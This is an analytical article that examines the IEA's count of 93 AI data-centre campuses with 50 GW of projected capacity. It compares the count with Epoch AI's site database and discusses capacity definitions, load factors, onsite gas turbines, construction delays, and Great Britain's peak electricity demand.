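The 93 AI factories average about 540 MW each, based on the IEA's total of 50 GW. If the IEA rounded that total to the nearest 5 GW, the average could be between about 510 and 565 MW.

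The typical campus may be much smaller than the average of 540 MW, because a few very large sites can pull up an average. For example, if ten of the campuses had a projected capacity of 2.5 GW each, they would account for 25 GW, half the total. The other 83 would share the remaining 25 GW, which is about 300 MW each, and no campus would be close to the average size.

The sizes in the April analysis suggest that the real list is uneven in this way. The 21 American sites have at least 17 GW of planned capacity in total. If all 21 are on the November list at their planned sizes, the other 72 campuses share at most 33 GW, an average of less than 460 MW each.

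The IEA's cost figures also suggest that fully funded multi-gigawatt campuses are rare. The April report puts planned investment in some of the largest data centres under construction at $20 billion to $50 billion each. At the agency's price of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that would pay for 0.4 to 1.25 GW, while a 5 GW campus would cost $200 billion to $250 billion. Either the investment figures cover only the first phases of the biggest projects, or they leave out some of the computers.

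### Epoch AI's inventory

Epoch AI's database is the best public guide to which campuses may be on the IEA's list, because it gives names, locations and sizes. AIAIAI.FYI's 18 November 2026 copy of the database has 96 sites, of which 76 were operating and 20 were under construction. "Operating" means that at least part of the site was running, so many of the 76 were also unfinished.

The database has since grown to 99 sites. According to Epoch AI, their computing equipment can draw 15.7 GW, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overheads. The average site has about 160 MW of IT power, but the five largest have 4.4 GW, or 28% of all the IT power, and the other 94 average only 120 MW. These are present capacities, so they can't be compared directly with the IEA's 50 GW, but a few large sites again hold a disproportionate share, as in the example of the ten large campuses.

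Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the rules for inclusion. Epoch AI focuses on data centres that began operating in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, and generally requires a site to reach about 100 MW of IT power when finished. It accepts smaller sites outside the United States so that American sites do not crowd out those elsewhere.

Even so, most of the sites are American. Epoch AI covers 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Texas, Ohio and Virginia also feature prominently in the IEA's April study of where developers are building data centres of all kinds. The IEA expected nearly all new capacity in Virginia and Ohio to extend existing clusters. It expected most new capacity in Texas to form new clusters, many of them near Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Austin.

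### Likely members

The table shows six large sites from Epoch AI's database. Five each have a different owner, and the Malaysian site has no listed owner. The power figures are estimates of IT power, which excludes cooling and electrical losses.

| Campus | Owner | Users | Power now (MW) | Planned power (MW) | Date for planned power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,531 | February 2027 |
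| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 824 | November 2026 |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | about 1,100 | July 2028 |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor Bahru, Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | 473 | 473 | October 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, Mount Pleasant | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | May 2028 |

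The planned figures for Abilene, Prometheus and Nusajaya are converted from the whole-site power, including cooling, given on AIAIAI.FYI's map. The map describes its "power now" column as whole-site power too, but the numbers match those Epoch AI publishes as IT power. The two columns are therefore not comparable, and sites look less complete on the map than they are.

Abilene had apparently reached its planned size. Multiplying its 824 MW by 1.4, the peak PUE that Epoch AI normally assumes for owners like Oracle, gives the planned 1,154 MW, so the gap between the two figures doesn't appear to reflect a missed deadline or an outdated estimate. The same is true of Nusajaya, where 473 MW multiplied by 1.4 gives the planned 662 MW.

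Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also use it. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power was 946 MW in mid-November. Its latest estimate is 300 MW higher, and with that increase Colossus 2 overtook New Carlisle as the largest site in the database. SpaceXAI may have brought a new phase into use, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate.

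Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* has a separate entry for the older Colossus 1, also in Memphis. It lists SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user, and puts the site's computing capacity in February 2025 at the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 now has more than seven times that capacity. If the IEA treats the two as one campus, they add one to its count instead of two.

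New Carlisle is the Amazon site that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI expects its total power capacity to nearly double to 2,310 MW by March 2028, more than four times the average on the IEA's list.

Fairwater Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site in Epoch AI's database, but only about 16% of it is in place. The finished campus would draw about 2.7 GW, including cooling and losses. It would rank well below Abilene in a list based on what is running today instead of projected capacity.

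Prometheus is less certain to be in the count because Meta didn't originally design it for AI. According to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), it began as a conventional data centre in 2017 and switched to advanced AI work in early 2025. The older buildings might not meet the IEA's definition, but the newer ones, which account for most of the planned capacity, probably would. In January, GlobeSt reported that Epoch AI expected the site to grow from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. In the November data, the site reaches a similar capacity, 1,328 MW, about a year and a half later, in July 2028.

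Nusajaya is uncertain for another reason. Epoch AI doesn't list who owns or uses it. If the developer built the halls for any tenant, the site may be an AI-focused data centre without being an AI factory. The same uncertainty applies to Kempas, a second DayOne site nearby with 422 MW of IT power. Together they could draw about 1.25 GW including cooling, so whether the IEA counts them noticeably affects its figures for South-East Asia, but not the world total.

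Meta's Hyperion campus, in rural Louisiana, is also in the database. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028, which would make it the fourth largest, behind Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that Hyperion could eventually grow to 5 GW. The largest of the IEA's 21 American sites has the same planned capacity, so it may well be Hyperion. Hyperion is also more than 100 km from any city of 100,000 people, and the IEA found only two of its 21 sites more than 65 km from one.

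If Hyperion is on the November list at 5 GW, it makes up a tenth of the 50 GW total. Epoch AI's figure, with cooling added, would be around 2 GW. Two careful researchers could therefore differ by 3 GW even if they agreed that the campus exists and on how much of it Meta has built.

### How much of the total these sites could explain

Eight American campuses in Epoch AI's database are large enough to have been among the IEA's 21: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Abilene, Prometheus, Hyperion, Stargate New Mexico, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin and Fairwater Atlanta, the last of which has 636 MW of IT power. AIAIAI.FYI gives planned whole-site power for six of them, which together come to 10.4 GW. The other two, Hyperion and Stargate New Mexico, would add 3.4 GW of IT power, or between 4.1 and 4.7 GW with cooling and losses.

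That comes to about 15 GW. If all eight are on the IEA's list, fewer than a tenth of the campuses account for roughly 30% of the capacity, and the other 85 average a little over 410 MW. Counting Hyperion at 5 GW would lower that average to about 380 MW. These averages assume that the IEA measures the power of the whole site, but a few campuses would still account for a large share of the capacity if it measured only the computers.

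The remaining sites are harder to guess. Google's Pryor campus in Oklahoma, for example, has 368 MW of IT power, and AIAIAI.FYI gives its planned whole-site power as 442 MW. That is less than the smallest of the 21 sites but close to the average for the remaining campuses. Pryor could easily be on the list if the IEA's threshold is 300 MW, but not if it is 500 MW. Epoch AI's database probably has dozens of sites whose inclusion depends on the threshold in the same way.

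### Why 93 and 96 are not the same list

The number of sites in Epoch AI's database depends mainly on how long the researchers have been adding to it, so its 96 sites don't confirm the IEA's 93. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced the database with 13 sites in November 2025. It had 17 when datacenterrichness described the largest AI campuses in *Data Centers 2026*, 96 a year after the launch, and 99 soon afterwards. The two totals happened to be close in the month when the IEA published its count.

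Similar totals also don't show how many campuses the lists share, since the totals would be the same with ten in common or 90. If 60 are on both, the IEA has 33 that Epoch AI lacks, and Epoch AI has 36 that the IEA lacks.

The IEA's list probably differs from Epoch AI's. A converted cloud data centre full of AI chips meets Epoch AI's definition but probably not the IEA's. Epoch AI's threshold is about 100 MW for American sites, and the IEA's may be higher. A higher threshold could explain the higher average on the IEA's list, but so could listing unfinished campuses at their largest planned size.

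A count can vary greatly with the rules for including campuses. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identified more than 350 projects publicly announced since early 2021 for campuses of over 100 MW, nearly four times the IEA's number. That total isn't limited to AI, and it includes projects once they are announced, whereas Epoch AI requires construction to have begun.

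There are also enough AI data centres in the world for two lists of this length to differ a great deal. Epoch AI estimated in *Largest AI Data Center* that the sites in its database had 5.2 million H100 equivalents in operation at the end of March 2026, about 26% of the 20.2 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Even the December estimate of 46% leaves more than half of the world's AI computing capacity outside the database.

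The lists are much more likely to agree on the biggest campuses. Epoch AI's researchers looked for those first and think they have missed few that are larger than the ones they found. A multi-gigawatt building site is also hard to miss in satellite images. So the lists probably overlap much more in gigawatts than in number of campuses. Finding an American campus in Epoch AI's database is good evidence that it is also on the IEA's list if it is 1 GW or larger, but weak evidence if it is 200 MW.

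### China and the Gulf

The IEA's April report says the United States has about half of the world's data centre capacity and about half of the capacity that developers have announced. If the 93 campuses were split the same way, around 25 GW would be in the United States. But those shares cover data centres of every kind, and AI campuses are probably more concentrated. Uptime Intelligence found that North America had 80% of the planned power in the giant data centre projects that companies proposed in 2025. The same share of the IEA's 50 GW would be 40 GW, leaving 10 GW for the rest of the world. Many of those projects may never start construction, so the true share could well be between half and 80%.

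Epoch AI uses a lower threshold for campuses outside the United States, so foreign campuses make up a larger share of its list by number than by power. A 60 MW campus might qualify abroad but not in the United States. If the IEA applies one threshold everywhere, or looks only for very large sites, it could count fewer foreign campuses than Epoch AI even if it searches more thoroughly abroad.

Epoch AI's method is likely to miss the most in China, because permits, company announcements and local news are scarcer there than in the United States. The group does study Chinese sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a report of 6 November 2026 on Huawei's Horinger data centre and the gap in computing capacity between China and its rivals. The IEA may have better leads, since it had figures for the AI clusters registered in China. But those clusters can be far smaller than the average campus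 on the November list, so China could have many AI sites and still contribute few of the 93.

In the Gulf, a single project could matter more than the number of sites. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. At full size, it would equal a tenth of the IEA's total, or about nine average campuses. Under its rules, Epoch AI would count the campus only once construction had started, and then probably include only the capacity of the phases it expects developers to finish.

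Plans in the region have also become riskier. The IEA warned in April that the 2026 conflict in the Middle East had exposed data centres to physical attack, and that this could affect where companies build, especially when a single site costs tens of billions of dollars.

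## What 50 GW of projected capacity measures

Developers, grid companies and journalists use "capacity" for at least four quantities, and the largest can be several times the smallest at the same campus. The table shows all four for an imaginary campus whose developer plans eight buildings of 125 MW each and has finished three.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Power in use | What the campus draws today | 200 |
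| Built capacity | What the finished buildings could draw if they were full of working equipment | 375 |
| Projected capacity | What the campus should be able to draw once every planned phase is complete | 1,000 |
| Requested connection | The most power the developer has asked the grid company to supply | 1,200 |

A journalist could accurately call this a 200 MW data centre or a 1,200 MW one.

Power in use is what a meter at the gate would show. It lags behind built capacity because operators install servers gradually after a building opens, according to the IEA's April report. The IEA adds in the same passage that data centres often start with a bigger grid connection than they need, which is why the last figure in the table is the highest.

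A request for a connection is also the weakest evidence that anyone will build a data centre. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) quotes a July consultation by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, which counts around 315 data centre projects waiting for connections totalling about 73 GW. Only about 2 GW of data centres have a connection. Forty of the projects have requests for at least 500 MW each, totalling 31.4 GW. If the IEA had counted such requests worldwide, its total would be far above 50 GW, because Britain's queue alone is larger than that. The separate 50 GW that the IET mentions, for 140 proposed British schemes, is much closer to a queue figure than to the IEA's count.

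Campuses that generate their own electricity have another figure in gigawatts, the capacity of their power plant. The IEA calculates that powering a data centre reliably with gas generators at the site requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. The 1,000 MW campus in the table would need 1,300 to 1,700 MW of generators, so treating the plant's capacity as the campus's demand would overstate that demand by 300 to 700 MW.

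### Which capacity the IEA means

The IEA's 50 GW is almost certainly the capacity of the campuses once they are finished. The phrase "projected capacity" in Morales's headline suggests this, and the other readings don't fit the numbers.

The 50 GW is projected capacity, not power in use. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their consumption to around 465 TWh by 2030, which implies that they used about 155 TWh in 2025, an average of 18 GW. The 93 campuses are only some of those data centres, so they can't have been drawing 50 GW a year later.

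The 50 GW is also very unlikely to be built capacity. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database include many of the world's biggest campuses, but together they can draw only 20.4 GW. Udinmwen's statement that the 93 facilities "could consume 50GW" is therefore true only if every campus is completed and all of them run at full power at the same time.

The headline gives no date for the 50 GW, and mentions 2030 only for the doubling of power demand. There may be no single date, since each campus has its own schedule. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach its planned size more than a year before Prometheus, and Hyperion's 5 GW has no date. If the IEA added up figures like these, the total combines capacity that developers expect in different years. By the time the last of the 93 campuses is complete, developers may have cancelled some of the others, and the IEA will probably have added new ones to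 its count.

### The computers alone or the whole site

Even for a finished campus, a figure in megawatts can refer either to the IT load, which is the computing equipment alone, or to the facility load, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's estimates use the ratio of facility load to IT load, called power usage effectiveness (PUE). A site that used power only for computing would have a PUE of 1.0, the lowest possible value. Despite its name, PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the computers do, so it wouldn't change if an operator installed chips that did twice as much computing on the same power.

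Morales's headline doesn't specify which load the 50 GW refers to, and the difference is considerable:

| PUE | IT load if 50 GW is the facility load | Facility load if 50 GW is the IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 41.7 GW | 60 GW |
| 1.3 | 38.5 GW | 65 GW |
| 1.4 | 35.7 GW | 70 GW |

Epoch AI usually assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to its computers' power, of 1.2 or 1.4. Its totals for all 99 sites imply an average of 1.3. If the 50 GW covers only the computers, the 93 campuses would need 10 GW more from power stations at a PUE of 1.2.

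The 50 GW is more likely to be the facility load. An energy agency is mainly interested in how much electricity the grid or an onsite plant has to supply, and a comparison with a country's peak demand makes sense only if the figure includes cooling.

One of the IEA's earlier comparisons is weak evidence for the other reading. It equated each of the 21 American campuses, at 600 MW to 5 GW, with 600,000 to 5 million households, which is 1 kW per household. The average American home uses around 1.2 kW over a year, so a 5 GW campus could match 5 million American homes only if it drew more than 5 GW, for example because the 5 GW excluded cooling. But the IEA may have had smaller households in mind, or rounded.

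The total could also mix facility load and IT load. The planned sizes probably come from developers, some of whom may announce the power for the whole site (facility load) while others announce only the power available for computers (IT load). If each made up half of the 50 GW, the campuses would need 55 GW in all at a PUE of 1.2.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

To convert capacity into a year's electricity, it is necessary to know how much of the capacity the campuses use on average. That share is the load factor:

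load factor = average power ÷ capacity

energy in a year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × load factor × 8.76

At a load factor of 100%, 50 GW of capacity would use 438 TWh a year. The table shows annual consumption at lower load factors, and what each total would be if the 50 GW covered only the computers and the PUE were 1.2.

| Load factor | Average power if 50 GW is the facility load | Energy in a year | Energy in a year if 50 GW is the IT load |
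|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 GW | 438 TWh | 526 TWh |
| 90% | 45 GW | 394 TWh | 473 TWh |
| 70% | 35 GW | 307 TWh | 368 TWh |
| 50% | 25 GW | 219 TWh | 263 TWh |

The result depends more on the load factor than on whether the capacity is treated as IT load or facility load. Raising the load factor from 50% to 90% adds 175 TWh, while counting cooling separately adds between 44 and 88 TWh.

According to the IEA, the data centres of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024. Once complete, the 93 campuses would use twice that a year, even at a load factor of 50%.

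No campus can reach a load factor of 100% over a whole year, even if its computers always run at full power. The owner has to provide enough power for the hottest day, when cooling uses the most electricity, and cooling uses less on most other days. If a site has a PUE of 1.2 on the hottest day and 1.1 on average, its load factor with the computers at full power all year would be 1.1 ÷ 1.2, or 92%.

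### How hard the campuses might run

Training AI models and answering users' requests produce different patterns of power use on a campus. A training job can keep a cluster busy day and night for weeks, but the chips repeatedly pause to exchange data, and faults or gaps between jobs leave them idle. If a cluster draws full power for 80% of its working time and half power during the pauses, it averages 90% of full power while working. If it is also idle for a tenth of the year, drawing 30% of full power, its average for the year falls to 84%.

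The load from users' requests rises and falls with the time of day. A site that runs at 90% of capacity for 16 hours and 50% for the other eight averages 77%. The operator can raise the average by training models at night or by accepting requests from other time zones.

Empty space lowers both figures. If racks fill only 80% of the halls, 84% becomes 67% and 77% becomes 61%. This effect should be largest just after a campus opens and shrink as the operator installs more servers, though some operators may always keep spare room.

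These percentages are illustrations. Metered readings from working campuses would be much better evidence, but companies publish few of them. The IEA describes data on the sector as patchy and wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically. To calculate its 2024 total for the four big companies, it had to derive the electricity use of Amazon Web Services from water figures.

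The IEA's own projections offer a rough check. In April, the agency estimated that the growth it expected would require $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030. Dividing that by the agency's cost per kilowatt for advanced AI sites gives the new capacity, and the projected rise in consumption gives the average power:

new capacity = $3.9 trillion ÷ $40,000 to $50,000 per kW ≈ 78 to 98 GW

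extra average power = (950 − 485) TWh ÷ 8.76 ≈ 53 GW

implied load factor = 53 GW ÷ 78 to 98 GW ≈ 54% to 68%

Applied to the 93 campuses, that range gives about 240 to 300 TWh a year.

The result depends on several simplifications. Ordinary data centres cost less per kilowatt than advanced AI sites, so the money would buy more capacity than the calculation assumes, and the true load factor would be lower. But companies will spend some of the money on new servers for existing halls and on sites that open after 2030. That would leave less new capacity to account for the extra consumption in 2030, so the true load factor would be higher.

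The range also reflects a sector that is still growing quickly and has many half-filled buildings, so campuses that have been complete for several years could well run above it. For the 93 campuses as a group, 50% to 70% seems reasonable soon after completion. Reaching 90% would require nearly full halls with very little idle time.

### Why the 50 GW is not a share of the 1,000 TWh

At a load factor of 50%, the 93 campuses would use the equivalent of 22% of the roughly 1,000 TWh that the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030. The figure would be 31% at a load factor of 70% and 39% at 90%. These percentages are not sound estimates of the campuses' share in 2030, because the 50 GW is their capacity once finished, and they may not all be finished by then.

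A campus contributes to the total for 2030 only through the buildings that operate that year, and a building that opens in July contributes for only half of it. Suppose the 93 campuses could draw 30 GW at the start of 2030 and 40 GW at the end, and grew steadily in between. Their average capacity over the year would be 35 GW. At a load factor of 70%, they would use:

35 GW × 0.70 × 8.76 ≈ 215 TWh

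That is about 21% of the sector's total instead of 31%. The 30 and 40 GW are examples, and the real figures depend on how many planned phases developers finish, and when. New buildings would probably also have a load factor below 70% in their first months.

Judging by its growth figures, the IEA doesn't seem to expect all 50 GW to be running at a high load factor by 2030. Skai.gr reports that AI data centres will need an extra 350 TWh a year by then. At a load factor of 70%, the finished campuses would use 307 TWh, or 88% as much. Some of that isn't growth, because many campuses already operate in part, but it would still leave little room for growth at smaller AI data centres, converted cloud sites and large campuses that developers have yet to start. Either many of the 93 campuses will still be incomplete in 2030, or the IEA expects them to run at a lower load factor, or both.

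The 50 GW also leaves out some of the AI work included in the 1,000 TWh total, because some sites are too small or too old to be on the IEA's list. AI's full share of the total would therefore be higher than that of the 93 campuses.

The IEA's data on construction plans can have a different scope from its data on consumption. In its April report, a chart of data centre consumption covers the whole sector, but the chart of installed and planned capacity beside it covers only commercial sites, which are run by big technology companies or leased to customers. The IEA found that installed capacity would at least double if developers completed every planned commercial project. It also projects that data centre electricity use will roughly double by 2030, but this doesn't mean it expects developers to complete all those projects. Some of the new consumption could come from projects not yet announced,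 sites outside the commercial category, or servers added to existing halls.

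## How much of the 50 GW may be built, and when

Developers will probably build most of the 50 GW, because the campuses are heavily funded and work has visibly begun at many of them. But some of it may not be running until after 2030, because grid connections and equipment can take longer to get than a data centre takes to build.

### Money and visible construction

All 21 American campuses that the IEA analysed in April were already under construction. If the IEA chose the rest of the 93 by looking for similar construction, few of them are only plans. A developer that has put up buildings and ordered chips would also lose much more by stopping than one that has only announced a project.

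According to the IEA's April report, five technology companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025, more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. The IEA expected this to rise a further 75% in 2026. The biggest cloud companies and neo-clouds together planned to spend $715 billion that year, while the entire US energy sector invested slightly less than $600 billion in 2024.

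At the IEA's price of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, 50 GW of AI campuses would cost $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion. At their 2026 rate of spending, the companies would cover that in about three years if they spent only on the 93 campuses. They also build other data centres and replace old servers, which would lengthen that time, but they have already paid for part of the 50 GW, which would shorten it. The full cost would be between half and two thirds of the $3.9 trillion that the IEA expects data centres to need from 2026 to 2030.

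Funding could still run short. The big companies' spending plans for 2026 would use almost all the cash their operations generate, so they are borrowing more. AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors have become more cautious since October 2025, and by February 2026 the neo-clouds had lost almost all the market value they had gained since the previous March. Microsoft could probably keep building through a bad year in the markets, but a neo-cloud that depends on new loans might have to stop construction partway through.

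### Waiting for equipment and grid connections

The IEA's April report gives these typical times:

| Requirement | Time |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| New memory chip factory | About 2 years |
| The data centre itself | 1 to 2 years |

These waits can overlap, so a campus's opening date usually depends on the longest one. If a developer applies for a grid connection and orders transformers on the same day, and the connection takes five years, transformers that arrive sooner cause no extra delay. A campus with a signed grid agreement and its equipment on order may only have to wait for construction.

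AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which uses three times as much silicon wafer as the same amount of ordinary memory. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose about tenfold, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the April report written by someone who reviewed the previous report, puts the lead time for high-end memory at one to two years. The IEA expected the shortage to last until at least late 2027. War in the Middle East has added another risk, because chip factories need helium and Qatar used to supply about a third of the world's.

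Even so, memory alone shouldn't prevent developers from filling the campuses by 2030. Analysts cited by the IEA think current memory production can support up to 25 GW of AI servers a year. If the 50 GW includes cooling and the power usage effectiveness is 1.2, the campuses need about 42 GW of servers, or less than two years of that production. They have to share the memory with every other AI data centre, but developers have several years to install the servers.

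### Gas plants at the campuses

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants, nearly always in the United States and nearly always fuelled by gas. The largest data centre to have relied mainly on onsite generation by April 2026 was in Tennessee. It started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines, then scaled them back when it got a 150 MW grid connection and a backup battery of the same size.

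Most such projects are at a much earlier stage. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 onsite plants with a total capacity of 50 GW, out of a pipeline of more than 75 GW. The 50 GW here is generating capacity, and it matches the AI factories' 50 GW only by coincidence. By February 2026, developers had begun clearing land or putting up buildings for 21% of the tracked capacity, up from 7% a year earlier. But the completed share was still only about 5%, and 75% showed no sign of work.

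Onsite plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the campus uses because turbines break down and need maintenance. A gas turbine is typically available for 85% to 95% of the year. Data centres usually aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

Suppose a 1 GW campus uses 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. If it has exactly ten, it gets full power only when all ten are working:

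chance of full power = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

With 13 turbines, it has full power as long as no more than three are out of action. The table shows how quickly reliability improves as spare turbines are added, if each one fails independently.

| 100 MW turbines | Plant capacity | Time below full power in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 GW | About 3,500 hours |
| 13 | 1.3 GW | 27 hours |
| 15 | 1.5 GW | 28 minutes |
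| 16 | 1.6 GW | 3 minutes |

The campus therefore needs 16 turbines to meet the target, which is 600 MW more capacity than it uses. With 50 MW turbines it would need 28, but less total capacity (1.4 GW), because each failure takes away less power. Both results fall within the IEA's range. Turbines that are available only 85% of the time could raise the requirement by another 25% to 45%.

Spare turbines don't help if the gas supply fails, because one pipeline often feeds them all. To guard against that, the developer needs either turbines that can also burn liquid fuel stored on site or separate diesel generators.

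The IEA assumes that 100 MW turbines cost $2,000 per kilowatt, so the 600 MW of spares would cost $1.2 billion, about 3% of the price of a 1 GW campus. Electricity from onsite plants can cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour with less reliable turbines, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. At a load factor of 70%, that difference would add $740 million to $980 million to the campus's annual electricity bill. A company that has spent $40 billion on a campus might accept the higher bill to open it a year or two earlier.

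Getting the turbines is harder than paying for them. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year for the whole world, and buyers in the United States alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Only about a tenth of that capacity was identifiably meant to power data centres directly. Skai.gr's report on the November Outlook mentions plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants in the United States, apparently including plants that would supply the grid. That is at least three years of the world's current turbine production.

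In April the IEA projected 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants at data centres worldwide by 2030. Some of that capacity would be spare, so the plants could meet 9 to 20 GW of demand. Even if all of that power went to the 93 campuses, at least 30 GW of their projected capacity would need another source, in most cases the grid.

### How often projects run late

In April 2026, several estimates suggested that between a third and a half of large data centre projects were late or likely to be. The estimates cover different sets of projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

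The estimate closest to the IEA's list comes from SynMax, a company that analyses satellite images. It found that about 40% of US data centres due for completion in 2026 were at risk of delay, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The projects it flagged, some for Microsoft and OpenAI, were likely to be more than three months late. The companies denied this. A delay of a few months in 2026 would make little difference to how much capacity is running in 2030.

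Some delays are longer. index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time* reports SynMax's findings on three Texas campuses that OpenAI is to use. At a 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, the first building was due in the second half of 2026, but images from early April showed clear progress on only one of six planned buildings. SynMax thought the first handover was unlikely before December 2027. At a 1.2 GW site in Milam County, construction had begun on one building. Of the three, SynMax expected only Abilene to meet its schedule, and Epoch AI's November data suggest that it did.

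Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) announces a white paper written with Marex, a financial services company that funds the research. One author calls some of the announced capacity "bragawatts". The announcement doesn't give the criteria for choosing projects or for classing them as behind schedule, so the 35-50% range is hard to apply to the IEA's 93 campuses.

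In a third estimate, the research firm Sightline Climate found that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of US data centre capacity due in 2026 was under construction. Bloomberg reported the figures, which led to headlines that half of that capacity would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline's sample leans towards publicly announced megaprojects, many of them from inexperienced developers. They say the two biggest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction.

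SemiAnalysis sells a competing database, but its criticism of the sample is persuasive. Its other main evidence is weaker. Over six months, it changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones. But it had already moved doubtful projects to 2028 or later, so a developer could miss its own date by two years without affecting the forecast.

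### What causes the delays

Even a developer that builds quickly can be late. In March 2025, DataOne planned to take four months to deliver the first 50 MW of a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for the neo-cloud Nebius. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the building's shell went up remarkably fast, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. In mid-December the site had about 25 MW running; the target for the end of the year was 100 MW. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between when a roof is finished and when operations start, and longer if the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then.

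OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico is probably on the IEA's list. Oracle and its partner STACK Infrastructure planned to power it with two onsite gas plants, each with emissions just below the threshold for stricter pollution rules. The state's environment department doubted that the plants could stay below that threshold, and ordered a public hearing after receiving around 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines in its plans with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas.

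The gas was to come through a new pipeline, but in March the state refused to let it cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. The onsite plant was meant to save the developers from waiting for the grid, but it is now causing a long delay.

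Local opposition contributed to that delay, as it has elsewhere. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 US projects with a planned investment of $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures that the IEA cites. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opponents rarely stop a well-funded project once it is under way, though they can add months to it. Projects that need rezoning before they can start are much easier to defeat. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed bans on new construction permits. At least four counties in Indiana had adopted such bans, but none of those four had any data centres.

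Outright cancellations seem to be concentrated among projects where work hasn't begun. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no progress by June.

### Speculative requests for grid connections

In Texas, requests for grid connections far exceed what developers are likely to build. By April 2026, large electricity users had asked ERCOT, the operator of the Texas grid, for more than 410 GW, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity.

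Knuhtsen and colleagues class 311 GW of these Texas requests as "phantom" demand. The IEA's AI factories are a much more select group, so the phantom share in Texas, three quarters, is a poor guide to how much of the 50 GW will never be built. Requesting a connection costs very little compared with building a campus. Speculative requests slowed when Texas began to require proof that a developer controlled its site and a study fee of at least $100,000, even though a 1 GW campus costs $40 billion or more.

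### A rough range for 2030

None of the studies of delays follows the IEA's 93 campuses, so any estimate for them rests on assumptions. Suppose the campuses have 15 GW in place at the end of 2026, somewhat less than the 20.4 GW at Epoch AI's 99 sites, and developers plan to add the other 35 GW at a steady rate over the next four years.

| What happens to the remaining 35 GW | In place at the end of 2030 |
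|---|---|
| All of it arrives on time | 50 GW |
| All of it arrives a year late | 41 GW |
| It arrives a year late and developers cancel a fifth | 36 GW |
| It arrives two years late and developers cancel two fifths | 26 GW |

The schedule in this example is probably optimistic. Meta has set no date for Hyperion to reach 5 GW. If the Abu Dhabi campus is also on the list, its later phases could come after 2030 even without delays. It seems plausible that between 25 and 40 GW will be built by the end of 2030. The rest could follow in the early 2030s if AI companies still want the capacity and can pay for it.

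## The comparison with Great Britain's peak demand

Demand on Great Britain's national network peaked at 47.3 GW last winter. The 93 campuses' projected capacity of 50 GW is about 6% higher, so "roughly equal" is a fair description. But the 47.3 GW figure leaves out power from small local generators. Including it raises the peak to around 60 GW, well above the campuses' total.

### Britain's peak in recent winters

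The 47.3 GW figure appears in NESO's *Winter Review and Consultation 2025/26* (2026). NESO, the National Energy System Operator, balances supply and demand on the high-voltage transmission network of England, Scotland and Wales. It recorded the peak on Monday 5 January 2026, during one of the few short cold spells in a mostly mild winter. Demand had last been that high in March 2018.

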